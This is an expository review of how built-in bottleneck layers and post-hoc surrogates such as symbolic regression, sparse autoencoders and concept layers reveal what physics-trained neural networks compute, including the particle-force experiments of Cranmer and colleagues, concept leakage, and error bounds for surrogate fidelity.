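# Post-hoc surrogates and built-in bottlenecks in neural networks trained on physics

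## What does a bottleneck guarantee, and what is a post-hoc surrogate?

Physicists and engineers train neural networks to predict how physical systems behave, from pendulums to turbulent air, and increasingly run them in place of slower numerical simulations. A trained network is a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and people cannot tell from its accurate predictions which physical quantities it depends on. One way to make this visible is to build the network with a bottleneck, a layer that all information must pass through to reach the output, and to make that layer narrow enough for a person to inspect. More often, the network already exists and has no such layer. Researchers then fit a simpler component to it, called a post-hoc surrogate, which imitates all or part of what the network computes. A surrogate might be a short formula, for example.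 It is usually far easier to read than the network, but what it shows about the network is less clear than what a bottleneck shows.

### A network that predicts a pendulum

One example is a small network that Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*. It takes the angle q and momentum p of a frictionless pendulum and returns the rate at which each is changing. A standard numerical integrator uses those rates to compute the pendulum's state a hundredth of a time unit later, and repeating the step produces a trajectory. The network has three layers of 64 units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed S-shaped function. The 64 numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activation.

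The pendulum's energy, which in these units is ½p² + 1 − cos q, is neither an input nor an output of this network. A researcher can look for it inside the network by fitting a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in an activation, plus a constant, that matches the energy as closely as possible over many states. The usual score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) calls a quantity decodable when the probe's R² on held-out states is within a small tolerance of 1.

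A quantity can be decodable from an activation even if the later layers don't use it. It is causally used if changing its internal representation changes the network's output in the corresponding way. To test this for energy, Liao and Cao replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with the value from another state, then run the rest of the network. If the output shifts to match the difference in energy, the network uses the energy. In their own pendulum network, the energy was perfectly decodable but unused.

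### What follows from a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a matter of wiring. Let x be the input, f(x) the output, and c(x) the few numbers in the narrow layer. The network has a bottleneck at c if

f(x) = g(c(x)),

where g stands for everything after the narrow layer. Two consequences follow at once.

If c(x) = c(x′), then f(x) = g(c(x)) = g(c(x′)) = f(x′).

If someone sets c to the value v, the output is g(v), whatever x was.

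Neither line depends on training, data or accuracy, so both hold even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Both fail if the network has a bypass, a route from input to output that doesn't pass through c. The output is then g(c(x), x), and two inputs with the same c can get different outputs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same factorisation for networks whose narrow layer holds human-named concepts, and describe the prediction as relying on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". They point out that a bypass makes it impossible to intervene on one concept in isolation. They also consider networks that predict the concepts as a second output. Editing the concept predictions in such a network doesn't change the main prediction, however accurate those concept predictions are.

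Any complete layer of the pendulum network also satisfies the equation if c is all 64 of its numbers. The guarantee is informative only when c is short and g is well behaved. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) proved that if the correct answers depend smoothly on n independent degrees of freedom in the data, a bottleneck followed by a smooth g needs at least n numbers. Without the smoothness condition, a single real number could in principle encode all n degrees of freedom, because it has infinitely many digits.

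### Mediation, naming and response

The claim that a network uses a physical variable can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Mediation means that the input affects the output only through c. Naming means that each coordinate of c matches a physical quantity, such as the angle. Response means that changing a coordinate changes the output in the way physics predicts. For example, raising the coordinate that stands for damping should make the predicted swings die away faster.

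The wiring guarantees mediation but not naming. If we replace c by φ(c), where φ is any invertible function, and let g undo φ first, the network computes exactly the same f with different numbers in its narrow layer. We therefore can't tell the two versions apart by how well they predict.

SciNet, the network of Iten and colleagues, compresses 50 successive positions of a damped pendulum into three numbers. A second part of the network receives only those three numbers and a time, and returns the pendulum's position at that time, so mediation holds by construction. To name the numbers, Iten and colleagues plotted them against the parameters of the simulated pendulums. One number followed the damping factor almost linearly, another followed the spring constant, and the third barely varied. The training had rewarded statistically independent numbers, and damping and spring constant varied independently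 in the data. In an astronomical example, where the network predicted the positions of Mars and the Sun in the sky, each of its two numbers was a mixture of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun. Iten and colleagues also suggest changing the numbers by hand and observing how the network's output changes, which would test response.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built in a different kind of constraint. Their network computes a single number H for each state and predicts the motion from its slopes: dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. H stays constant along the predicted motion whatever the weights are, because the two terms in its rate of change cancel. H is not itself a bottleneck, because the output cannot be computed from the value of H alone. A pendulum, for example, has the same energy at the top and bottom of its swing but different rates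 of change. The version that works from video does have a bottleneck of two numbers, from which the network computes H.

Whether H is the energy is an empirical question. On simulated pendulums, H came close to the energy, up to an added constant. A real pendulum loses a little energy to friction, which the architecture cannot represent. On real pendulum data, the Hamiltonian network's test error on the rates of change was nearly three times that of a plain network (0.0060 against 0.0022). Kemunto and colleagues compared a Hamiltonian network with their plain network on simulated data, with matched size, training and integrator. Over about 16 periods, the Hamiltonian network's average energy drift was 42 times smaller (0.0002 against 0.009). Its drift levelled off early but did not vanish, as one would expect if the learned H is close to the energy but not identical to it.

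A bottleneck's coordinates can change each time the network is trained. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a bottleneck and then reconstruct it, on 55 theoretical pressure curves for thin airfoils that differed only in angle of attack and in how strongly the airfoil was curved. Four trainings with a two-number bottleneck gave four different sets of coordinates, but in each set a weighted sum of the two numbers recovered either parameter with an R² of at least 0.9999. In a harder case, with 124 simulations of turbulent flow, weighted sums recovered the angle of attack fairly well (R² of 0.88 to 0.94) and the airfoil's thickness poorly (0.13 to 0.29), although only those two parameters varied.

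Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, found the same freedom in the choice of coordinates when they compressed pendulum videos into two numbers. Their training objective rewards the information that the numbers carry about the future, which doesn't change under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. They therefore had to fit probes to the trained network to confirm that the numbers encoded the angle and angular velocity. A simpler check is to plot the numbers against guessed parameters, but the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) warns that this works only if the network happens to have separated the parameters already. Narrowing the choice of coordinates requires stronger assumptions. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) argues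 that its coordinates are unique up to reordering, sign changes and a separate re-expression of each coordinate, provided that the training data are grouped by instance and other conditions hold.

Researchers can also impose the names, as Koh and colleagues do by training each coordinate to match a human label, such as the presence of bone spurs in an x-ray. Even then, a coordinate can carry more than its label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines this problem, known as leakage, as the concept layer passing on information about the target that the labels do not contain. One of its tests is to retrain the model on shuffled concept labels, which hold no information about the input. If the predictions rely only on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance.

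Response has to be tested separately. Koh and colleagues do not expect interventions to give meaningful results where a model predicts its concepts inaccurately, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that some interventions lower a model's accuracy. However, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), models that leak can still respond well, provided that the intervention does not overwrite the leaked information. A coordinate can therefore do well on response even if it falls short on naming.

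### Four kinds of surrogate

A formula is the most compact surrogate. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) record a network component's inputs and outputs over sample data, then run symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits them. The search mutates and recombines candidate expressions and keeps the best one at each level of complexity. The user picks one and can replace the component with it. For the plain pendulum network, an ideal search would return p for one output and −sin q for the other. Tan and colleagues used this method to recover force laws from graph networks whose messages between particles they had constrained during training.

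A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes it as computing coefficients z = σ(Uh + b) from the activation h, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and rebuilding the activation as ĥ = Dz plus a constant. The columns of D are the dictionary, and training reduces the squared error while keeping most entries of z at zero. z is much longer than h because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on/off features stored in one number as their difference. No linear readout recovers more than half the variance of either feature, but a readout that cuts off negative values recovers nearly all of it when both features are rare. A sparse autoencoder therefore restricts how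 many coefficients may be active at once, not the width of the layer.

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a sparse hidden layer, but it predicts a network layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only decomposes the result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that its true computation is known. The transcoder's directions matched the true ones more closely, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the sparse autoencoder's.

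A layer of named concepts replaces the learned dictionary with quantities that a person chose beforehand. For the pendulum, these might be angle, angular velocity and energy. Koh and colleagues build this layer into the network before training. The post-hoc version leaves the trained network unchanged and fits two maps, one from the network's activation to the chosen quantities and another from those quantities to the output.

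### The part that the surrogate leaves out

Let h be the original activation (for a transcoder, the layer's original output) and ĥ the surrogate's version of it. The reconstruction error e is the difference between them, so that

h = ĥ + e

on every input, for good surrogates and bad ones alike. The size of e relative to the variance of h is the fraction of variance unexplained. With g now standing for the layers after h, the original network computes g(ĥ + e). Splicing means running the network with ĥ in place of h, which gives g(ĥ), and fidelity is the closeness of that output to the original one.

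Some methods keep e in the calculation as an extra term. The combined model then reproduces the original output exactly on the input at hand because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the error terms absorb whatever the surrogate fails to capture. This match is exact by construction and would hold even if ĥ were zero.

If the later layers receive only h, the spliced network has a real bottleneck. Its output depends only on the surrogate's variables z, so equal z gives equal outputs, and setting z fixes the output. The original network has no such bottleneck, because the reconstruction error e also reaches its later layers. Two inputs can agree on every variable in z but differ in e and give different outputs, and setting z does not fix the output because e can still vary. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that a connection read off a transcoder's weights belongs to the original model only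 to the extent that the transcoder and the model agree, and that the method does not bound how far the approximation error distorts the connection.

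## What changes when the same network is trained with and without a bottleneck?

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the same kind of network, one with a narrow layer and one without, trained on the same simulations of particles that attract or repel one another. The two versions predicted the particles' accelerations about equally well. In the narrow version, the numbers passed between particles closely matched the forces, up to a change of coordinates. In the wide version, the most variable of these numbers had almost no linear relation to the forces.

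### A graph network for particles

Each simulation contained four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The particles interacted, depending on the dataset, through springs, electric charges, or an attraction that weakened with distance r as 1/r or 1/r². The network received every particle's position, velocity, mass and charge at one instant and had to predict each particle's acceleration.

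It was a graph network, which treats the particles as points linked in pairs and works in three steps:

1. For each pair, a small network takes the properties of the receiving particle i and the sending particle k and returns a list of numbers, the message eₖ.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages sent to particle i.
3. A second small network, u, takes the properties vᵢ of particle i and the summed message, and returns the acceleration u(vᵢ, Σeₖ).

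Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. However, the training data contained only accelerations, so the network was not explicitly trained to make its messages represent forces.

All information about the other particles has to pass through the summed message. The receiving particle's own properties take a separate route to the output, but they don't reveal where the other particles are. The summed message therefore mediates the influence of the other particles however many components it has. Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training it:

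- The free network had messages of 100 components, with no restriction.
- The bottleneck network had messages of two components in two dimensions and three in three dimensions, to match the force.
- The L1 network had 100 components, and its training loss included their average absolute size, multiplied by 0.01. Components that don't improve the predictions then shrink towards zero.
- The KL network also had 100 components, but each was a random draw from a bell curve whose mean and spread the network computed. The loss included a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departing from a standard bell curve, so a component avoids the penalty only if it carries no information.

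### Comparing the messages with the forces

To look for forces in the messages, Cranmer and colleagues selected the message components with the highest variance (for the KL network, the highest divergence), taking two for 2D simulations and three for 3D ones. They then fitted each selected component as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives the R² of these fits.

| Force and dimensions | Free | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
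|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The bottleneck network always scored at least 0.947, while the free network never scored above 0.036. The L1 penalty worked as well as the bottleneck for springs and power laws but failed completely for charges. Prediction accuracy did not reflect these differences. The bottleneck network's test error was within 20% of the free network's on every dataset, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Only the KL network predicted much worse, with nearly 70 times the free network's error in the worst case.

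### Why a message of the right size encodes the force

Cranmer and colleagues explain the bottleneck result with a short argument. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass, so that a particle's acceleration equals the total force on it. If only particle k acts on particle i, the prediction must equal the force fₖ from that particle:

u(vᵢ, eₖ) = fₖ.

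If several particles act on it, the prediction must equal the sum of their forces:

u(vᵢ, Σeₖ) = Σfₖ = Σu(vᵢ, eₖ).

Applying u to a sum of messages therefore gives the same result as applying it to each message and then adding. A continuous function with this property is linear. If the message has exactly as many components as the force, u must also be invertible, because it has to produce forces in every direction. Inverting u turns the force back into the message, so each message component is a weighted sum of the force's components. The argument does not determine the weights, which may depend on the receiving particle, for example on its mass.

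The next step was symbolic regression on the most variable message component. For springs in two dimensions, the search on the L1 network returned

e₁ ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical displacements from the receiving to the sending particle. This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The simulated spring force has components 2Δx(1 − 1/r) and 2Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message is about 0.30 times the horizontal force plus 0.68 times the vertical force. The formula has the right dependence on distance, but the component is a mixture of the two directions.

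The search recovered the correct force law from the bottleneck network in all eight cases in the table, from the L1 network in six, from the KL network in four and from the free network in none. Two of the KL successes came from networks with an R² of only 0.332 and 0.214, so the search can recover the law even when the linear fit is poor. The same kind of search found only poor fits when run on the raw simulation data, without a network to break the problem into parts.

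Cranmer and colleagues also built a version in which each message is a single number, an interaction energy. The network adds these to the particles' individual energies and computes the motion from the derivatives of the total, as in a Hamiltonian network. For charged particles, the search returned 0.0019q₁q₂/r, the correct form for the energy of two charges q₁ and q₂, plus terms that don't depend on position and so don't affect the motion.

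### Is the force missing from the free network?

The low scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover at most three of the free network's 100 message components, and u can give little weight to a component even if its variance is high. Cranmer and colleagues also predicted message components from forces, whereas a linear probe would predict forces from the message. A component equal to the force plus a larger unrelated quantity would score badly on their test, even if u could use another component to subtract that quantity.

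There is also reason to expect the free network's messages to contain the force, because u(vᵢ, eₖ) = fₖ holds for messages of any length. If the network predicted perfectly for any number of particles, applying u to the full message would give the force. With 100 components, u can't be inverted, because the message can contain other information that u ignores or cancels. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, but the free network predicted about as well as the bottleneck network and had no other source of information about the other particles. The same applies to the L1 network on charges in three dimensions, whose test error (0.94) was slightly lower than the bottleneck network's (0.99) even though its R² was 0.002.

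The table shows that the bottleneck made the force easy to find, but it doesn't show that the free network did without the force. Studying the bottleneck network also can't show what the free network does, because the two were trained separately and have different weights. A more direct test would fit a probe from all 100 components to the force and then intervene along the probe's directions, as Liao and Cao did for energy.

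Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with four particles in two dimensions and found a smaller difference between the networks. For each of four force laws, they ran symbolic regression on the two most important message components. It found the correct form in four of eight searches on the free network, which again had 100 components, and in all eight on the bottleneck network. For springs, both formulas from the free network contained only the vertical displacement Δy. But springs also pull horizontally, and the free network's average error was small (0.24, compared with a variance of about 56 in the accelerations). The horizontal force must therefore have reached the output through the other 98 components, or through some part of these two that the formulas missed.

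Tan and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't fix the message size in advance. Training starts with 100 message components and gradually sets to zero those that vary least across a sample of 10,240 inputs. This pruning ends about two thirds of the way through training. It gave the correct form in all eight searches, although one formula had a small constant added to a term and another lacked Δy. Prediction errors were close to those of the bottleneck network. Tan and colleagues say the method needs no prior knowledge of the system's dimension, but they describe pruning until the message matches that dimension and give no rule for stopping when it is unknown. The pruned network also ends up with a built-in bottleneck, so its formulas do not describe a network trained without one.

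In both power laws, the force is proportional to each particle's mass, but the recovered formulas lacked the receiving particle's mass. Tan and colleagues point out that the message could be a force, which u then divides by that mass, or already an acceleration. Because the predictions are the same either way, even a bottleneck of the right size leaves some doubt about which physical quantity it holds.

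### Probing for named concepts

Koh and colleagues compared image networks with and without a bottleneck, and probed whole layers instead of selected components. The networks either graded the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays or identified 200 species of bird from photographs. The bottleneck networks had one labelled unit for each of 10 clinical signs in the x-rays or 112 attributes of the birds. The standard network had a layer of the same width but wasn't trained on those labels.

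Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on the standard network predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck networks did. For x-rays, the average correlation with the true concepts was 0.72 for the best probe and 0.84 for the bottleneck, and the typical error was 0.68 for the probe and 0.53 for the bottleneck. For birds, the probe got 9% of the attributes wrong and the bottleneck 3%. The bottleneck networks graded arthritis slightly better than the standard network, but they misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

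This gap is much smaller than the one in the particle experiments. A probe of the whole layer could find a good deal of information in the standard network about concepts it had never been trained on. The gap also has a different cause. Both of Koh and colleagues' networks had the narrow layer, so the labels caused the gap, whereas the particle networks had no labels and differed only in how training restricted the message. Koh and colleagues argue that an accurate probe is necessary for interpreting a network after training but not sufficient, because even with one it is unclear how to change an activation so that it alters a single concept.

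### What else a bottleneck's coordinates can carry

Concept labels make a bottleneck easier to read, but they don't prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a set of handwritten digit images that contained no 4s or 5s. They trained a network to output the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

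The first network was trained without the odd and even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", or between "5" and "not 5". Small differences between probabilities therefore indicate where the image lies relative to the others, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) similarly describes the concept values as a projection of the data that preserves some of its structure.

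Leakage can be worse when the labels omit something that the task needs. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had only two units, labelled with the signs of the first two numbers. A network given the true labels scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck network scored 0.999, because joint training had encoded information about the third number in the two units. Adding a third, unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably learn to represent the missing concept.

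*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) concludes that these models have no true bottleneck, because training requires each coordinate to contain its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else. The network's predictions still depend on the input only through these coordinates, but a coordinate's name doesn't describe all the information in it.

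On two sets of images with known generating factors, the coordinates of standard networks reduced uncertainty about unlabelled task-relevant factors by 35% and 46%, beyond what the concept labels already reveal. For concept bottleneck models, the reductions were 28% and 18%. A training penalty on this extra information brought it to zero on both sets, but accuracy at recognising an object's shape then fell from 99.9% to 24.9% on one set and from 100% to 30.1% on the other, although the models still predicted the concepts perfectly. Most of the original accuracy had therefore depended on information outside the named concepts. Someone reading only the concept values would have missed this information, a concern that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) raises about leakage in general.

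The recent reply *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are rarely complete. In its main example, a model identifies birds from 500 unlabelled numbers and only 22 named attributes. The training loss also penalises misidentifying birds when the true attributes replace the predicted ones. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. It predicted the attributes almost as well and benefited more when they were corrected. The largest weights in its final layer were also mostly on the same attributes as in the model without leakage.

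Even if the model responds well to interventions, its predictions don't pass through the named concepts alone, because the 500 extra numbers bypass them. The paper counters that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete. That is true of explaining why a prediction is correct. But the output of a model without leakage or a bypass depends only on the named concepts, unlike that of the leaky model.

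Leakage also varies between designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* finds no sign of it in its own model but strong leakage in an earlier one, whose final layer uses information about the answer contained in continuous concept values. Replacing such values with yes-or-no values leaves less room for leakage, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even these can leak when there are enough of them. Most physical variables, such as forces and angles, would lose precision if converted this way.

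The particle networks have a different safeguard against extra information, because their messages must add up like forces and have only as many components as the force. If such a network predicted perfectly, its messages would have no room for anything else. In practice, a linear fit to the force with an R² of 0.947 leaves about 5% of the variance in the bottleneck's messages unexplained. This remainder could be noise, a nonlinear distortion or additional information.

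## When would a guarantee about the surrogate hold for the original network?

In the original network, the reconstruction error bypasses the surrogate's variables z, so a fact about the surrogate may not hold for the original network. Showing that it does hold requires an argument based on how closely the two agree, and on which inputs and interventions they agree.

### The conditions for transfer

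Let X be a set of inputs, such as all pendulum states below a certain energy, and let I be a set of interventions, including the option of doing nothing. Each intervention needs a version for both networks. For example, changing one coefficient of a sparse autoencoder adds a vector to the surrogate's activation ĥ. The matching intervention adds the same vector to the original activation h and leaves the reconstruction error e in place. Write s(x, i) for the surrogate's output on input x under intervention i, and f(x, i) for the original network's output. Suppose that

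|f(x, i) − s(x, i)| ≤ δ for every x in X and every i in I.

If two inputs have the same z, the surrogate gives them the same output, so the original network's outputs for them differ by at most 2δ. If an intervention sets z to v, the surrogate's output no longer depends on the input, and the original network's output stays within δ of the surrogate's. With δ = 0, these are the guarantees of a built-in bottleneck, restricted to X and I. A built-in bottleneck needs no such restriction because its guarantee applies directly to the original network.

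If the two networks disagree somewhere in X or I, the guarantee may still hold for the original network, but showing this takes separate evidence. Researchers usually measure fidelity only without interventions. On an ordinary input, the original network computes g(ĥ + e). After an intervention that moves ĥ to ĥ′, it computes g(ĥ′ + e), and there may be no input that produces the activation ĥ′ + e.

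### Two small examples

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, F with variance 0.99 and r with variance 0.01, and the output is F + 10r. In a fluid simulation, F could describe the main flow and r a small disturbance that grows quickly. A surrogate that keeps only F explains 99% of the activation's variance but loses about half of the output's variance, because the missing term 10r contributes 10² × 0.01 = 1.00 of the total 1.99. If r had a variance of only 0.001 and F had 0.999, the loss would still be 9%.

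The loss arises because the reconstruction score weights each direction by its variance, but the later layers can weight it quite differently. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch in a language model. A standard sparse autoencoder had 593 dictionary directions clustered around one high-variance direction, although replacing the activation's value along that direction barely changed the output, except at the start of the text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two in that cluster.

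Splicing would expose the missing r, because the output would be visibly wrong, but it doesn't expose every error. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation, a and b, are equal on all data, as mass and charge would be if every simulated particle had a charge equal to its mass. If the original network outputs b and the surrogate outputs a, their outputs agree on every data point, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity. But if a researcher adds 1 to a alone, the surrogate's output rises by 1 and the original network's output stays the same. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference, because it appears only when a and b are unequal. A researcher who relied on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the network uses a.

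### How far an error can spread

A bound on the activation error gives a bound on the output error if we know the Lipschitz constant L of the later layers. This is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two activations. If |h − ĥ| ≤ ε for every input in X, then

|g(h) − g(ĥ)| ≤ L|h − ĥ| ≤ Lε.

If L is also valid for the new activations, the bound covers an intervention that adds the same vector to h and ĥ, because the distance between them doesn't change. It does not cover a surrogate that replaces the later layers with its own computation, such as the one that outputs a.

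For a plain network, multiplying the largest stretch of each remaining weight matrix gives a valid L, as long as no unit's function has a slope above 1. If a surrogate replaces the first of the pendulum network's three layers, three weight matrices remain. If each can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 3, L is at most 27. The true value may be much smaller, because successive matrices rarely stretch the same direction most.

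Networks that simulate physics usually take each prediction as the next input, so errors accumulate. Suppose that the surrogate's one-step prediction is always within δ of the original network's, and let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the original network's one-step prediction. If both start from the same state and dₜ is the distance between their trajectories after t steps, then dₜ₊₁ ≤ Λdₜ + δ. Adding up the contributions over T steps gives

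d_T ≤ δ(1 + Λ + … + Λ^(T−1)) = δ(Λ^T − 1)/(Λ − 1).

For Λ = 1.1 and T = 50, the error can reach about 1,164δ. For Λ = 1 it can reach 50δ, and for Λ = 0.9 it never exceeds 10δ. The one-step bound also has to hold at every state the surrogate's own trajectory visits, and this trajectory may leave X.

These worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic. For the exact motion of the frictionless pendulum, in steps of 0.01 time units, Λ is about 1.01, because nearby states separate fastest when the pendulum points straight up. After 1,000 steps the factor is about two million. But a pendulum that only swings back and forth never reaches that position, so its errors grow far more slowly.

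### Why an average error is not enough

The bounds depend on ε, the largest error on any input in X. Papers usually report an average instead, such as R² or the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose one surrogate is exact on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and wrong by 10 on the last, while another is wrong by 0.1 on all of them. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but ε is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

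An average error can support claims about average behaviour on inputs drawn in the same way, but not about one particular input or about activations that only an intervention produces. With a mean squared error of 0.01, for example, at most 1% of inputs can have an error of 1 or more. The root-mean-square error of the output is also at most L times that of the activation. In the example with F and r, L is √101, or about 10.05, and the activation error is 0.1, so the bound is 1.005, close to the true value of 1.

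Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, makes a similar argument about distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Training constrains the small network only through the outputs it compares, on the inputs it samples. Wang cites a study of distilled models for computer code that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores.

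### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't fully trust it for any input. Rudin recommends models that people can interpret directly.

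Rudin also argues that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. This resembles the example with a and b, except that the correlation is imperfect. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

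The concern about features is more serious for surrogates of physical networks, because perfect fidelity doesn't remove it. The surrogate that outputs *a* matches the original network on all the data and could replace it there, but it still misdescribes how the network works. Perfect fidelity may also be hard to achieve. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, generating explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions is computationally intractable.

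However, we can know that a surrogate is wrong somewhere without knowing where or by how much. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science relies on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use others, such as the van der Waals equation. They can also add correction terms one at a time and check that each is very small under the conditions where they use the law.

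Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan adopts an account on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. By this standard, leaving out r would be acceptable if the output were F + 0.01r but not if it is F + 10r, although the reconstruction error is the same in both cases. Sullivan finds that two leading kinds of post-hoc explanation often fail this standard: scores for how important each input is, and descriptions of the smallest input change that would alter a decision.

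The comparison with the gas law therefore supports surrogates whose limits someone has worked out. Physicists know when the gas law fails because they can check it against a more accurate theory. Researchers can likewise run the original network and measure how much the surrogate disagrees with it, on as many inputs and interventions as time allows. Agreement would still justify claims only about the network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show that the physical system works in the same way.

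### Measuring disagreement under intervention

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines a distance for comparing a detailed causal model with a simpler one. The distance covers both inputs and interventions. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, plus a list of allowed interventions. In one example, the detailed model describes winds and sea-surface temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific. The simpler model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño.

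A function τ translates each detailed state into a simple one, and a matching function ω translates each detailed intervention. There are then two ways to predict the effect of an intervention i. One is to carry it out in the detailed model N and translate the resulting state. The other is to translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model S. When both models receive the same inputs x, the distance between them is

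α = max |τ(N(x, i)) − S(x, ω(i))|,

where the maximum covers every input and every allowed intervention. If α is 0, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. Otherwise, α is the largest error that the simple model can make, which is the kind of bound that transfer requires.

The value of α depends on which interventions are on the list. In the example with a and b, if the list includes adding 1 to a alone, α is at least 1. If every intervention must keep a and b equal, α is 0, and the surrogate is a perfect abstraction. This restriction could be reasonable for someone studying how the network responds to realistic changes, but not for someone trying to learn which coordinate it uses. Beckers and colleagues restrict the list because some interventions have no clear meaning in the simple model. For example, they doubt that changing a gas's temperature while holding its pressure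 and volume constant makes sense under the ideal gas law.

A simple intervention can also correspond to many detailed ones. A room could average 70°F with one corner overheated and the rest freezing, but someone who sets it to 70°F doesn't normally heat it that way. Many different activations of a pendulum network could likewise stand for the same energy. For such cases, Beckers and colleagues define a version that averages over the likely ways of carrying out each intervention. It also averages over inputs but takes the worst case over the simple model's interventions, so it is stricter than a single average over everything.

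Their definitions assume finitely many variables and values, so in principle one can check every case, but a neural network's activations have far too many possible values for that. Testing a sample of inputs and interventions gives only a lower limit on α, because the worst case may lie outside the sample. For small circuits, automated solvers can check whole regions of inputs. Beckers and colleagues also show that if the detailed model is itself an approximation with error α, and S is an exact abstraction of it, then the error of S relative to the true system is at most kα. Here k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies differences between the states of the approximation and those of the true system, so it plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant L.

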